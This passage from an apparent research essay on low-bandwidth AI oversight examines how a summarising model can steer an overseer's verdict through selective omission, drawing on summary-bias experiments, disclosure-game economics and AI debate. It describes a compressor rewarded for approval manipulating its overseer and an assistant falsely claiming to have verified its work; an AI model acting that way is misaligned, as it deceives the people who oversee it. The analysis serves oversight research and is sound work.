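An instruction to keep the "most material" facts makes this loss more likely, because a caveat can look unimportant on its own, just as the care home's fire-safety grant can.

The researchers then took summaries that had flipped a decision, added the missing context facts and had the model decide again. For filings, this restored the original decision in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The gap was narrower for calls, at 33 per cent compared with 19 to 27 per cent. Missing context therefore explains some of the flips, but most persisted after the researchers added it back.

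The choice of compressor also affected decisions, which agreed only about 75 per cent of the time when two compressors summarised the same document. Some compressors tended to lower forecasts and others to raise them, although nobody had rewarded them for either. An overseer could correct for this bias only if someone had measured it for that particular compressor.

### Choosing between two summaries

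Lee and colleagues tried two remedies, the simpler of which was a better prompt. They told the compressor that another model would decide from the bullet points alone, and that the bullet points should lead to the same decision as the full document. They also asked it to include the comparison needed to interpret each number, and warned it against including vivid facts that were unlikely to matter.

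To follow this prompt, a compressor has to work out which decision the full document supports and then choose facts that will lead the reader to the same one. This is useful if the compressor gets that decision right, but it means the reader mostly repeats a decision the compressor has already made.

The other remedy, "agentic context compression", adds a model that acts as a checker. Two different models each write a summary using the better prompt. The checker looks for points on which the summaries disagree, searches the source for the relevant words and reads short passages around them. It must make at least four such checks. It then picks the summary that exaggerates less or, if they exaggerate about equally, the one that covers more of the source. The checker can't combine or edit the summaries, because early tests showed that editing made the results worse.

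In one case, Lockheed Martin's managers called Golden Dome, a missile-defence project, an opportunity they could not yet quantify, and warned that they couldn't rule out further problems with some older programmes. One summary presented Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and left out the warning. The other kept both qualifications, and the checker chose it. Gemini gave a neutral forecast from the full transcript and from the chosen summary, but an optimistic one from the rejected summary.

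| What the reader saw | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A summary of the most material facts | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to preserve the decision | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The checker's choice of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the prompt. The checker's additional gain is too small to distinguish from chance. On earnings calls, even the two remedies together clearly helped only one of the two decision-making models. About a fifth of decisions still flipped, roughly three times as many as with rereading.

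The checker is also unlikely to notice a fact that both summaries omit, because it concentrates on disagreements. Two models with similar training and the same prompt may well omit the same things.

These summaries were long by the standards of low-bandwidth oversight. Twenty bullet points come to around 250 words, or about 660 bits at the rate Saunders used for typical English, compared with 27 bits for Christiano's safer message set. The researchers also tried limits from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 documents. Longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but even at 40 points the flip rate stayed well above the flip rate from rereading.

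### People who decide from a summary

Summaries can also change people's decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries by language models. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62 per cent, although the university reports it as "32% more likely".

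The researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive, so this figure doesn't describe the effect of a typical summary. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025), an early version of the study, suggests that such reversals are rare. Depending on the model, 1.6 to 4.0 per cent of summaries of Amazon reviews turned a positive review negative or the reverse. Positive reviews more often became neutral summaries, in 6 to 7 per cent of cases with three of the models and 21 per cent with the fourth.

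The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), gives an average of 26 per cent, counting every change between positive, neutral and negative. All these models are small or several generations old. The measure also doesn't isolate omission, because a summary can change category by dropping a complaint or rewording it.

The researchers checked for one kind of omission by splitting each source into thirds and measuring how closely the summary resembled each third. In the published version, about 10 per cent of summaries favoured the beginning. If a review opens with praise and ends with a serious fault, a summary with this bias could play down or omit the fault. Someone assembling a file for an overseer could mislead them in the same way by putting the convenient details first.

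In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how reading order affects a summary's influence. In the study, 278 people read descriptions of four products, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, and gave an opinion after each step. Some read the summary before the reviews and others after. The researchers' estimates imply that the summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, but by only 0.4 when they read it second. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones.

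The reviews were about equally influential in either position. When the two sources conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Wang and colleagues created the conflicts by editing real Amazon summaries by hand, for example changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use". Their experiment tests summaries that contradict the source rather than summaries that omit information. Still, it suggests that reading some of the source afterwards can undo much of a summary's effect, but a low-bandwidth overseer cannot do this.

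Readers may not become suspicious of a slanted summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) offers some evidence of this from an experiment with more than 1,200 people, in which summaries emphasised either harms or health benefits. Participants found the summaries that emphasised harms more useful, but the emphasis made no significant difference to how much they trusted a summary.

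Other researchers have studied the summaries themselves without measuring their effect on decisions. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined news summaries by 27 models for framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission that affects how readers interpret an event. The models' summaries often contained more framing than human-written ones, especially on science and public health. What counts as framing is a matter of judgment, and the experts who labelled a sample of the summaries agreed only moderately.

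Lee and colleagues also cite Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that summaries of scientific studies often omit details that limit a conclusion's scope. They cite other research that found summaries of opinions can amplify the majority view and weaken the minority one. If that happened with the care home, the summary might leave out a few residents' objections because staff and officials made more comments. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI summaries made polarised discussions look balanced. Because summaries can distort opinion in either direction, an overseer can't apply one standard correction.

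### Overseers who already know the answer

An overseer usually knows what the system has concluded before checking its work. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people trying to catch a model's mistakes. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They saw its answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

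Doing research made participants who saw GPT-4's answer more confident in it even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Their final accuracy was about 74 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 73 per cent for ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer.

Half of the 106 also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, and it slightly reduced accuracy among the first group of participants. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. In this arrangement, the model under review influenced both people's initial beliefs and where they looked for evidence against those beliefs.

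Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants treated support for any claim in the argument as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but it is also reasonable to trust a source that is right three times in four, and a plausible wrong answer may be easier to support than to refute. The group that saw no AI answer was too small to show which explanation is correct. In the shopping experiment, people changed their minds when researchers showed them contrary reviews. Participants in this study had to find the contrary evidence themselves, after reading an argument for the other side. Access to the full context may help much less if the summary determines what the overseer looks for.

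In another experiment, with 192 people, reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong but didn't improve their accuracy overall.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried something closer to amplification. GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into subtasks and proposed answers. People answered the subtasks on which the model was least confident, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but had no effect on tasks that involved detecting deception. The researchers think it didn't help there because the model's subtasks covered the topic of each conversation rather than whether the AI in it was acting deceptively.

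Their test had only 122 questions across all the tasks, but the result fits the worry about fragments. The people could answer each subtask correctly and still miss the pattern that mattered, because nobody had asked them about it.

Overseers with full access may also choose to rely on a short version. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people supervising AI agents face more material than they can follow. They cite experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan, in effect a summary written by the system under review, as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

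### When the decisive evidence is visible

A persuasive account of an AI's work seems much less dangerous if the overseer can also see the evidence against it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by five models acting as overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's criteria or violated one. The overseer saw the options and excerpts from customer reviews, then accepted or rejected the recommendation.

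The researchers varied whether the assistant gave no description of its own checks, a short one, or a detailed one. In the most elaborate version, it falsely claimed to have verified the criterion that the restaurant violated. The overseers rejected between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the wrong recommendations, whatever the assistant said.

The excerpts always included the review that exposed the error, so this experiment doesn't test omission, and Chen and colleagues say that concealed errors remain an open question. A false assurance didn't make the models ignore a review they could read, but in the financial experiment, true summaries changed up to a third of decisions. This suggests that missing information is a greater danger than an overseer's failure to use the information it has. The comparison is loose, because the experiments used mostly different models, and spotting a restaurant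 that breaks one clear rule is easier than weighing mixed evidence about a company.

The overseers did, however, reject more of the correct recommendations as the assistant's descriptions became more elaborate. When the excerpts didn't name the restaurant they were about, the average rate of wrongful rejection rose from 39 to 60 per cent. For Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 58 to 96 per cent, while the rates for the two Claude models changed much less.

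When the assistant gave no description, naming the restaurant in each excerpt cut the share of correct recommendations that Gemma 3 27B rejected from 37 per cent to 5 per cent. The overseer saw the same reviews in both cases, but the unlabelled excerpts did not show which restaurant each review was about. Copies in Christiano's tree could often face this problem, since the security argument favours sub-questions that reveal little about where they came from.

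Even with labels, some overseers rejected correct recommendations because no review confirmed that the restaurant met every criterion. Omission alone would rarely win approval from an overseer that treats missing confirmation as a reason to reject, but such an overseer would also reject a lot of good work.

### Summaries of summaries

When there is too much material for one summary, designers can add layers. In a recursive method, a model summarises short passages, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until one remains. OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books took this approach, and Xu and colleagues cite it as an early success in applying task decomposition to a realistic task. Anthropic has used a similar structure, hierarchical summarisation, to monitor computer use, in which a model operates a computer for someone.

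An error in the lowest-level summaries can pass all the way up, because whoever writes the next summary sees only the summaries below it. A missing caveat is especially hard to catch, because the headline it qualified still makes sense without it. In the financial filings, one round of compression reduced context from 25 to 9 per cent of the facts. If another round reduced it at the same relative rate, context would make up only about 3 per cent. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because a short summary leaves less to cut in the next round.

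Lee and colleagues tested two parts of such a system. In the first, a model compressed sections of a document separately and the researchers joined the results. This flipped about 30 per cent of decisions for both filings and calls, so it was no better overall than compressing the whole document at once. In the second, a model merged summaries from two different compressors without seeing the source. The flip rate fell to 25.6 per cent for filings and 21.7 per cent for calls. A second layer can therefore help if the summaries below it preserve different facts, but it can't recover a fact that none of them contains.

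They also tried their checker in a commercial product that forecasts share returns for institutional investors. The product shows how a deployed system can guard against a misleading summary, although it doesn't involve overseeing an AI. If a summary leads to a different decision from the full document, the system sends the case through the checker, and if the disagreement remains, it keeps the original document.

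This safeguard requires a reader who has already made the decision using the full document. An investment firm can arrange that because its documents are long but safe to read. In low-bandwidth oversight, the summary would be unnecessary if a reader could safely judge the full context.

The product's results also suggest that a flip may not always be a mistake. With the checker's summaries, the correlation between forecast and actual returns was 8.3 per cent higher than with the full documents and 23.8 per cent higher than with plain summaries. The correlation with plain summaries was therefore about 12 per cent lower than with the full documents. A short text may help a reader who gets lost in a long one. But the paper gives no margin of error for these figures, and several of its authors work at financial firms.

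### A combination that nobody tested here

Steering under low-bandwidth oversight involves a strict limit on the message, a value judgment, and a compressor whose reward depends on the verdict. None of these experiments has all three, and neither does the Old Bailey experiment by Wei and colleagues.

| Experiment | Limit on the message | Judgment | Rewarded for the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 20 bullet points | Forecast of share returns | No |
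| UC San Diego | No strict limit | Whether to buy a product | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No strict limit | Opinion of a product | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No strict limit | Whether a restaurant meets set criteria | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Three turns of argument | Whether a defendant is guilty | Yes |

The Old Bailey experiment has the incentives closest to those of a summarizer trying to manipulate its overseer, but its model prosecutor could also invent evidence, and guilt is largely a question of fact. The financial experiment sets the clearest limit and best measures changed decisions, but its compressors had no incentive to favor one forecast over another. Its flip rates therefore show how much damage careless selection can do, and a compressor trained to win approval could do more damage.

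None of the experiments on summaries measured whether readers corrected for a compressor's selection of facts after being told how it had chosen them, so the economists' model of a wary reader remains largely untested in this setting.

The missing experiment looks feasible. Value judgments often have no agreed right answer, but researchers could compare an overseer's verdict on a short message with the same overseer's verdict on the full context, as the financial experiment did. They could train a compressor on files like the care home's, reward it for the overseer's approval, and reject any message containing a falsehood. A second compressor that picked true details at random would show how many of the changed verdicts came from the length limit alone.

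## Fixed rules, random samples and follow-up questions

A compressor can steer the overseer only if it has discretion over what to include, so an obvious remedy is to give it fewer choices. Designers can decide in advance what every message must cover, select details at random, hide the proposal from the compressor, or let the overseer ask for particular facts. These methods need only one compressor, but some of them mostly let someone else choose the details.

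### A set list of items

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, showed that rules limiting a sender's discretion can make disclosures more informative under certain conditions. Their sender can prove only some of what it knows. In the model, as Antić and Chakraborty (2022) describe it in *Selected Facts*, the sender has several signals, each favourable or unfavourable, and may reveal only one. It wants the reader to think that many are favourable, whether or not they are.

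Letting a compressor choose what to report can make the overseer less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all care homes ought to close, and an inspector makes twelve independent checks on each home. Each check supports closure 50 per cent of the time if the home ought to close and 20 per cent of the time if it ought to stay open. If the compressor may choose which one check to report, it can find one that supports closure for nearly all the homes that ought to close, but also for 93 per cent of the others. Even an overseer who allows for this will be right only 53 per cent of the time. If a rule names the check that the compressor must report, the overseer is right 65 per cent of the time.

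In this example, the overseer is more accurate when the compressor has a little discretion than when it has none. If the compressor may choose between two named checks, the overseer is right about 70 per cent of the time, because the compressor's failure to find a favourable result in either check is informative. With six checks to choose from, the figure falls to 62 per cent.

Readers can sometimes limit the sender's discretion without anyone enforcing a rule. Antić and Chakraborty report that it may be best for Fishman and Hagerty's reader to put the signals in an arbitrary order and assume that every signal before the revealed one was unfavourable. The sender then does best to reveal its earliest favourable signal, which makes the assumption correct. In the example above, the overseer would close a home if shown a favourable first or second check, but not if shown a favourable third. A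 favourable third check would count very slightly against closure, because it implies that the first two were unfavourable.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested how people behave when a sender chooses which evidence to show a reader. In one part of the experiment, senders had 3, 10 or 50 signals and could show up to three. The reader knew how many the sender had. The correlation between the truth and the reader's guess was 0.15 with 50 signals, 0.62 with 10 and 0.59 with 3. Cutting the number of signals from 50 to 10 helped a great deal, but giving senders only 3, which let them show everything, brought no further gain. Requiring senders to show three signals would have changed little, because senders with many signals hardly ever showed fewer.

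Readers in the experiment knew how many signals the sender could choose from, and they trusted a given message less when there were more, but they didn't discount it enough. In three of the four conditions that allowed selection, their guesses were too high by 10 to 12 percentage points on average.

A fixed list has another advantage for a low-bandwidth overseer, because the message only has to give the answers. When a compressor instead picks three details from a catalogue of 800, identifying them takes nearly all of the message's 27 bits. With a fixed list, 10⁸ possible messages are enough to answer 26 yes-or-no questions. The twelve care-home details would need only 4,096 possible messages, which a person could go through in about 34 hours at 30 seconds each.

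However, somebody has to know in advance which questions to ask. If designers picked 26 questions at random from the catalogue of 800, they would on average cover fewer than one of the twelve details that matter here. People who know about care homes would do far better, but their choice of list would still affect verdicts. With a list covering fire safety, finances and staffing, the total is +5 and this home closes. If the residents' frailty and wishes replace finances and staffing on the list, the total is −2 and the home stays open.

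Whoever writes the list at least has to write it before seeing the case, so they can't tailor it to each home. Designers can test a list on old cases by comparing the verdicts it produces with those of people who read the full files. A list works best when the cases are similar. It is unlikely to include a question about whether the manager was in the room when residents gave their views, and an AI system doing something new may raise considerations that nobody has listed.

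People also adapt to what a list measures. Farina and colleagues cite research finding that published report cards for heart surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients and left sicker patients worse off.

### Details picked by lot

If a device outside the compressor's control draws three of the twelve details at random, the overseer reaches the right verdict 66 per cent of the time, counting a tie as a rejection. Several copies of the overseer could each read their own random set of three and vote. A majority vote is right about 79 per cent of the time with five copies and about 95 per cent with 25, though no copy reads more than three details.

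An overseer can treat a random draw as a fair sample without having to work out the compressor's goal. But a wary reader who knows the direction of selection can learn more from chosen details than from random ones, as in the two-attribute model.

Voting works in this example because no single detail dominates. Suppose eleven details favour closure by +1 each, and the twelfth counts −15 because the only other home in the county is about to shut. The total is again −4, but three-quarters of the possible triples leave out the twelfth detail and lead to approval. A majority vote of five triples is then right only about 10 per cent of the time, and adding more triples lowers that figure.

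Adding up the weights that the copies report, instead of counting their votes, would raise this to 76 per cent, since one sighting of the −15 outweighs the fourteen other details in the five triples. But the copies would have to put a sensible number on each detail, and they can't if its importance depends on something in another triple. In a file of 2,000 details, a random triple would contain both the fire-safety failure and the grant that cancels it about once in 670,000 draws. Even with a single decisive detail, a 95 per cent chance that at least one copy sees it would require about 2,000 triples.

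Somebody also has to divide the file into details before the draw. As the earlier example of duplicated documents showed, an owner who repeats the convenient facts can bias a random sample without tampering with the selection.

### Hiding the question

A compressor can't aim at a verdict that would help it if it has no information about which verdict that is. Designers could therefore ask for a summary of the care home's file without mentioning the proposal. A compressor trained to win approval would then gain nothing by favouring the fire-safety failure over the residents' frailty, because either might count against the proposal.

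But it would then struggle to judge what is relevant, as Christiano's copies do when the purpose of a sub-question is hidden from them, and it might report the building's age instead of the ambulance service.

Zhao (2023) studies a related problem, whether banking regulators should disclose the models they use to assess banks. Disclosure helps banks understand how their assets would perform in different economic conditions, but it encourages banks with socially undesirable assets to manipulate their reports.

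A better compromise may be to tell the compressor that the decision is whether the home should close, but not whether the system proposed closing it or keeping it open. The compressor could then identify frailty and transport as relevant. If the system proposed closing and keeping open equally often, slanting the summary would not win more approvals.

This protection is weak if the compressor can infer which side the proposal takes. A file full of letters objecting to a closure makes the proposal obvious. If nine proposals in ten are for closure, a compressor can learn to favour closure without being told anything about the case. A compressor that belongs to the system making the proposal may already have access to it, and one with its own aim of closing homes can favour closure whatever was proposed.

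### Letting the overseer ask

Designers could let the overseer ask for particular details instead of trying to control what the compressor volunteers. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how much a listener can achieve with a single check. In their model, a speaker knows two aspects of a case and always wants the listener to accept a request. The speaker may claim anything, but the listener can check one aspect before deciding.

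In their first example, each aspect is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the listener ought to accept if the two add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker does best to check one aspect and accept if it is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision in a quarter of cases. It is better to let the speaker point to an aspect and accept only if its value reaches some threshold, z. For thresholds of at least 1/2, the probability of a mistake is

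(2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)²,

where the first term covers good requests that the listener rejects and the second covers bad ones that the listener accepts. The sum is smallest when z = 2/3, and is then 1/6.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better in this example, and their reasoning also applies to the care home. Suppose closure is right only if the building is dangerous and the residents can move safely. An overseer who checks only the building can't tell a home where both are true from one where only the building is dangerous, and an overseer who checks only the residents can't tell it from one where only the move is safe. So whatever rule the overseer follows, the probabilities of a mistake in these three cases add up to at least 1. Still, with two aspects, the best rule errs in at most a third of cases overall.

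The listener should sometimes choose at random what to check. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a lawyer who claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and a judge who has time to investigate only one. The judge can't tell from one testimony whether the two conflict. But if they agree, the lawyer has to misreport at least one, and a random check has an even chance of finding the false report. With ten equally likely versions of each testimony, the judge errs in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent under the best non-random rule. Random checks may help when one detail changes the meaning of another, provided the compressor has to make a claim about both.

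The listener has to stick to the announced rule. A low-bandwidth overseer is well suited to this, because a lookup table's responses are fixed. Glazer and Rubinstein show that even a listener who could abandon the rule would have no reason to, because one of the speaker's best strategies makes following it the listener's best response.

Choosing the question may matter less than one would expect. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) ran a version of the model with 192 people. Each sender held two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and made a claim about both. The receiver saw one card and was supposed to accept only if the two added up to at least 11. Receivers were right 78.2 per cent of the time when they chose which card to see and 76.7 per cent when the sender chose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the published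 version, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) also report that having evidence helps receivers.

Receivers who could choose which card to check didn't choose especially well. Senders nearly always showed their higher card, but receivers checked the higher claim only 65 per cent of the time. They would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had always checked the higher claim and accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and the card matched the claim and was at least 7. A demanding standard of evidence was worth more to receivers than being able to choose which card to check.

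A reader can also use a test to encourage disclosure. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024), the reader announces a test with only a few possible results, and a sender who has evidence then decides whether to reveal it. The sender may have no evidence, so silence doesn't prove that it is hiding something.

Suppose a home's true score is 55 out of 100 and the test has a pass mark of 50. If the reader values silent homes at 70 when they pass and 25 when they fail, the owner does better to stay silent and get 70 than to prove the 55. But if the pass mark were equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 70, the home would pass only a quarter of the time. Silence would then be worth about 36 on average, so the owner would rather prove the 55. Lichtig and Mass show that the best test has an uncertain standard for cases in the middle. A fixed standard would tell the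 reader more if senders disclosed the same amount either way, but it can leave her worse off by leading them to disclose less.

Overseers could copy this by varying how they check the compressor. But Lichtig and Mass's sender can reveal the exact truth in one disclosure, which a compressor limited to three details can't do.

Follow-up questions use little bandwidth if the overseer chooses them. A yes-or-no answer adds one bit, whereas a further detail that the compressor chooses can add almost ten. If there are about 85 million possible three-detail messages, four yes-or-no answers would raise the number of possible exchanges to about 1.4 billion, or about 30 bits.

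Follow-up questions are limited by what the overseer thinks to ask. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener knows what the two aspects are. An overseer who reads about the fire-safety failure, the falls and the monthly losses might well ask whether the residents can move safely, but it has no particular reason to ask who was in the room when they gave their views. It could ask whether there is anything else it should know, but the compressor would then choose the answer.

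### Putting omitted details back

Another check is to add omitted details to a summary and see whether the verdict changes, as Lee and colleagues did with missing context in financial documents. Testers who can read the full file could try to detect steering by restoring one detail at a time.

In the care-home example, this test fails on the most misleading message. The three details that favour closure most sum to +9, and restoring either of the −3 details still leaves +6. Changing the verdict takes at least four restored details. For example, both of the −3 details and two of the −2 details bring the total to −1. Of the 126 possible groups of four, only six produce a negative total and another twelve produce a tie, which also counts as a rejection. A tester who restored details at random would have to put back six of the nine before rejection became more likely than not.

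An honest but balanced message does worse on this test. If a compressor reports the falls, the empty beds and the residents' frailty, the total is +1, and restoring any one of six omitted details would reverse the verdict. Restoring details one at a time therefore identifies close verdicts, and a compressor can pass the test by slanting its message more.

Testers could restore the most important opposing details together, but they would first have to identify them, which is most of the work of judging the case. The test is therefore more useful for training and auditing a compressor on old files than for protecting an overseer who has to decide now.

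### Longer messages

The most direct remedy is to let the overseer see more details. Antić and Chakraborty, in what they call a preliminary draft, show that a sender who must reveal more facts has a harder time getting its way, even when the reader knows how the sender selects them. In their simplest case, all relevant situations are equally likely, and the reader accepts a request whenever it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The sender can win every time if it can pair each bad case with a different good case that matches it in the facts shown. Requiring more facts removes some of these pairs, and requiring every fact removes them all.

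Farina and colleagues found that when senders had ten signals, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between the truth and the reader's guess from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 signals, they found no significant gain. A somewhat longer message may therefore help little when the file is very long.

The care home shows how far the limit might have to rise. Here the compressor picks whichever true details most favour closure, the overseer adds up what it sees, and the catalogue again contains 800 details:

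| Details in the message | Highest total the compressor can reach | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +9 | 9 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | +11 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 7 | +8 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | +2 | 3 × 10²² |
| 11 | −1 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Going from three details to ten makes the message set about 300 trillion times larger, but a determined compressor still gets the home closed unless the message includes an eleventh. The set of eleven-detail messages would be far larger than the one Christiano felt fairly safe with, though still smaller than the size he considered unsafe. Designers might have to accept much of the risk of corruption before they gained any protection against the worst steering, although longer messages would help sooner against a merely careless compressor.

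How much risk to accept depends on how much harm each failure does. Steering makes the verdict wrong in one case, while a corrupted copy can corrupt others. Suppose corruption would do 10,000 times as much harm as one wrong verdict. A longer message that prevented one wrong verdict in every ten cases would then be worthwhile only if it caused corruption in fewer than one extra case per 100,000.

Testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low. At Christiano's pace, that would take one person about a year and a half. But random trials reveal little about what an attacker could find by searching, and a longer message gives the attacker more to search through. Nobody seems to have measured how both risks change as messages get longer.

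Designers could avoid exposing every overseer to long messages by having an isolated reader go through the whole file in a random 1 per cent of cases. This reader would return a single bit showing whether it agreed with the overseer's verdict, so a reader corrupted by something in the file could pass on nothing worse than a wrong answer. If steering had reversed 300 verdicts in 1,000 cases, ten full readings would find about three of them. That would be enough to cast doubt on the compressor, but the other 297 verdicts would stand until somebody reopened those cases.

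## Two compressors with opposite aims

A compressor that aims to get the care home closed has no reason to mention the residents' frailty, but one that aims to keep it open does. Designers could therefore use two compressors with opposite aims and show the overseer a message from each. Trials with opposing lawyers work roughly this way, and AI researchers have studied a version called debate since 2018.

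### Three details from each side

Suppose each compressor sends its three strongest details, and the details for closure sum to +9 while those against sum to −8. The overseer adds up all six, gets +1, and approves a closure it would reject if it saw the full context.

| Details from each side | For closure | Against closure | Simple total | Wary estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +9 | −8 | +1 | +1 |
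| 4 | +10 | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | +11 | −12 | −1 | −2 |
| All | +11 | −15 | −4 | −4 |

If each side sends four details, the result is a tie, which leads to rejection only because the overseer needs a positive total to approve. The simple total doesn't turn negative until each side sends five. The case for closure rests on a few heavy details and the case against it on many moderate ones, so a limit of three details per side hides 2 points of the case for closure and 7 points of the case against it.

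The opponent still reduces the overseer's error a great deal. A single compressor that favoured closure and could send six details would reach +10, an error of 14 points rather than 5. The remaining error favours whichever side's reasons are concentrated in a few details. As with a single compressor, a hundred more details of −1 each would not change what the overseer reads.

How much this matters depends on the length of the file. By a rough calculation, if all the weights are random draws from the same range, an overseer who adds up three details from each side of a twelve-detail file would reach the right verdict about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for six details picked at random. With a hundred details in the file, the figures fall to a little over 60 per cent and about 58 per cent respectively.

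A wary overseer can also infer that each of the six details it hasn't seen weighs between −2 and +2, because each side sent its strongest details and the weakest from each side weighs 2 points. The true total could therefore be anywhere from −11 to +13. If all weights between −2 and +2 are equally likely, the overseer's best estimate is still +1, with only about a 64 per cent chance that approval is right. The overseer therefore knows that the matter is unsettled and can ask each side for another detail. The side for closure then has only a +1 to offer, which shows that its strong points have run out, and the estimate drops to −2.

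The overseer can make this inference without working out which way either compressor is biased, because the designers gave the two compressors opposite aims. But it has to read both messages together, and a catalogue of 800 details allows about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of six, far more than the 10⁸ messages that Christiano felt fairly safe with.

### When rivals bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competing parties will between them reveal everything relevant. They assumed that the decision-maker can verify whatever the parties disclose. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which variables matter and what a party wants may not need competition, because suspicion of anything withheld can be enough. Competition isn't generally sufficient for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but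 it can be if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

The encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* describes when opposing litigants will lead a naive decision-maker to the truth. Both must have the same information and access to verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them must prefer the decision that the decision-maker would reach with full information.

The care home example meets the last condition because one compressor aims for the verdict that the full context supports. If that compressor could send all twelve details, it would, and even an unwary overseer would reject the closure. Limited to three, it can't show the overseer all the evidence it has to prove its case.

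*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies two debaters trying to persuade a listener who can hear only two arguments in total. Five aspects of a case each support one of two outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that most of them support. Both debaters know all five aspects, but each can cite an aspect only if it really supports his side.

There are 32 possible combinations of the five aspects. In 30 of them, each debater has at least one aspect to cite, so a listener who hears one argument from each and takes them at face value just learns that there is something to be said on both sides. To do better, the listener needs a rule about which arguments defeat which. The fewest combinations that lead to a mistake are:

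| Who speaks | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One gives an argument and the other replies | 3 |

An opponent therefore helps only if he can respond to what the first debater said. When both speak at once, the listener does slightly worse than with a single speaker and a well-chosen rule.

Under the best rule for replies, if the first debater cites aspect 3, the second can win only by citing aspect 4. Citing aspect 1 loses, although aspect 1 is just as important, because a debater who avoids aspect 4 in effect admits that it supports the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein found hints that people already reason this way. They asked 58 students to imagine that an opponent had cited Tuesday's television schedule as evidence that one channel was better. The students could reply with equally good evidence from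 Wednesday or Thursday, but not both, and 69 per cent thought Wednesday was the better reply.

A low-bandwidth overseer could store such a rule in its lookup table. But the rule assumes that the listener knows there are exactly five aspects, all equally important and independent, which is rarely true of moral reasons. It is also hard to state in ordinary language. When Glazer and Rubinstein allowed only rules that sort the aspects into two natural groups, such as Far Eastern cities and others, the best debate produced seven mistakes, more than a single speaker produced under a good rule.

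A different rule removes the mistakes altogether. The first debater must name three aspects that he claims support him, and the second wins only by proving that one of them doesn't. The first debater can then win only if most aspects support him, yet the listener never has to check more than one. This works because the first debater can make a claim that covers more than the listener can read, and his rival has a reason to find the false part.

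### A dispute that narrows to one pixel

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate game based on the same idea. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each gains from exposing the other's errors. Unlike the two compressors, the agents choose what to argue for, and both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

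In one example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. The debate follows one line of argument to its end, and if both agents are skilled, the result is evidence about all the lines they didn't follow.

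Debate should therefore be good at finding facts that cancel other facts. If the care home's file includes the grant for fire-safety work, the compressor arguing against closure has a reason to look for it and can report it instead of a −2 detail. The six details then add up to −1, and the overseer correctly rejects the closure.

Irving and colleagues explain the method's power by analogy with the theory of computation. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with the first agent on question q after that agent says x and its opponent replies y. The first agent can be sure of winning if

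∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

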